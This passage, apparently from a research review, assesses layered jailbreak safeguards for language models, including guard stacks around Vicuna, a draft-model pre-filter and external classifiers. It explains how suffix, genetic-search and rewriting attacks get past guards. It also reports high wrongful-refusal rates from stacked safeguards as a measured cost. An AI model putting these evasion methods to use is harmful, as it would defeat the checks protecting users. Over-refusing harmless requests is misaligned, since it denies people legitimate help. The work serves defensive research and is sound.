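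The stack around Vicuna greatly increased wrongful refusals. Vicuna alone failed to answer 8% of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. This rose to 26% with the guard model and 83% with all seven safeguards. Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model lowered attack success by about one percentage point but raised wrongful refusals by 57 points. Testing the safeguards separately would have suggested a rate of 60% for the full stack. It refused 23 requests that no safeguard refused alone, because some safeguards change the prompt or the system's instructions and so affect the input to the next one.

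A fair test of diversity would compare two models with a single, stricter model at the same rate of wrongful refusals. A single model with a stricter threshold also stops more attacks and refuses more harmless requests, so using two models is justified only if they stop more attacks at that rate.

### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* uses transfer, usually a worry, as a defence. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a tiny model with about 130 million parameters writes 20 draft answers to it. A guard model checks the prompt with each draft, and the system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts look unsafe. The drafts' quality doesn't matter because the user never sees them.

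Shared failures weaken a stack but help this design, because a jailbreak that fools both the large and the tiny model can be detected from the unsafe drafts it produces. It doesn't have to work every time. Harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft, so a few unsafe ones out of 20 are enough of a warning.

With the better of two draft models, the guard missed 57% fewer attacks that used computed suffixes than when it read only the prompt. For fluent jailbreaks from a genetic search, it missed only 7.74% fewer. This fits the transfer rates, which reached 0.88 for the suffixes but were mostly below 0.2 for the fluent prompts. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer and checking that could take over five minutes on the experiment's hardware.

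None of this requires the tiny model to represent refusal as the large one does. OPT-125M, the better draft model, is a plain pretrained model, so it may have little refusal for a jailbreak to overcome. The system also treats a draft that refuses as a warning sign, so it can detect a jailbreak prompt even when the prompt fails on the tiny model. The drafts may help mainly by making the request in a confusing prompt explicit.

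An attacker could look for prompts that make the large model answer harmfully and the tiny one write something innocent. The paper describes such an attack but does not run it, and argues that it would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens. This difference offers little protection, because Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred between models with different tokens, and an attacker who only rewrites prompts and looks at the answers doesn't need the tokens to match.

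It is also uncertain how often the system would block harmless requests from ordinary users. It passed 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the guard alone, but these were everyday instructions. One classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, with a threshold meant to block 1% of everyday instructions, blocked 26% of harmless requests that looked a little like harmful ones.

### A classifier beside the model

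Angell and colleagues conclude from their distillation experiments that developers should rely more on external classifiers. They argue that stronger safety training cannot stop an attacker from developing jailbreaks on a distilled copy of the target. An external classifier has a single task, so it doesn't have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. Developers can audit and update it separately from the model. It can also check a finished answer, which may be easier than producing a good one.

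Angell and colleagues attribute transfer to a flaw in how models represent text in general. This complicates the argument, because many classifiers are fine-tuned language models. If the flaw is that general, a classifier built on a similar model should inherit it. An attacker who can see which prompts a classifier blocks may also be able to copy it.

Tests of the safeguards around Vicuna offer some evidence that a detector reading the target model's own activations can fail along with the target. A simple classifier on Vicuna's middle-layer activations separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones well, with an AUROC of 0.93, and blocked 89 of the 100 harmful ones. It blocked only 30 of the 800 attack prompts, although 700 of those came from searches aimed at other safeguards or at none.

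On Llama 2, the same kind of classifier blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed against the model anyway.

The guard model did far better on Vicuna's 800 prompts, blocking 786, though about three-quarters of the 800 worked only on Vicuna. It appears to belong to Meta's Llama Guard line, whose classifiers come from the same broad family as Vicuna, but that relationship evidently didn't make it vulnerable to the same prompts.

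That success depended on the attack. The 800 prompts put framing sentences before each harmful request and left the request unchanged. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used another language model to rewrite the requests, 19% got past the guard and drew a harmful answer, though this attack tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. The same attack succeeded 22% of the time with no guard. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the searches against safeguards started from prompts already prepared against unprotected Vicuna. Still, the guard seems to have added little here.

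The difference makes sense if models represent harm and refusal separately. Framing can make a model less likely to refuse a request that it still recognises as harmful, and a guard that only checks for harm will still find it. Rewriting hides the harm itself. If models share a concept of harm, as the experiments with transferred directions suggest, a good disguise should work on the guard as well as on the model it protects. A guard would then help most against personas and similar framings, and least against disguises.

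Choosing a guard from another company should help somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Neither study tested jailbreaks. A test could compare two equally accurate guards, one built on the target's own pretrained base and one on another company's, by counting how many of the jailbreaks that succeed against the target each guard misses.

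Giving the guard model the answer as well as the prompt may matter more than who built the guard. A disguise that makes a request look innocent may not do the same for the answer. In one case from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Llama Guard 2 classified a garbled request for a fake news story as safe when given only the prompt, but flagged it when also given Llama 3 70B's reply.
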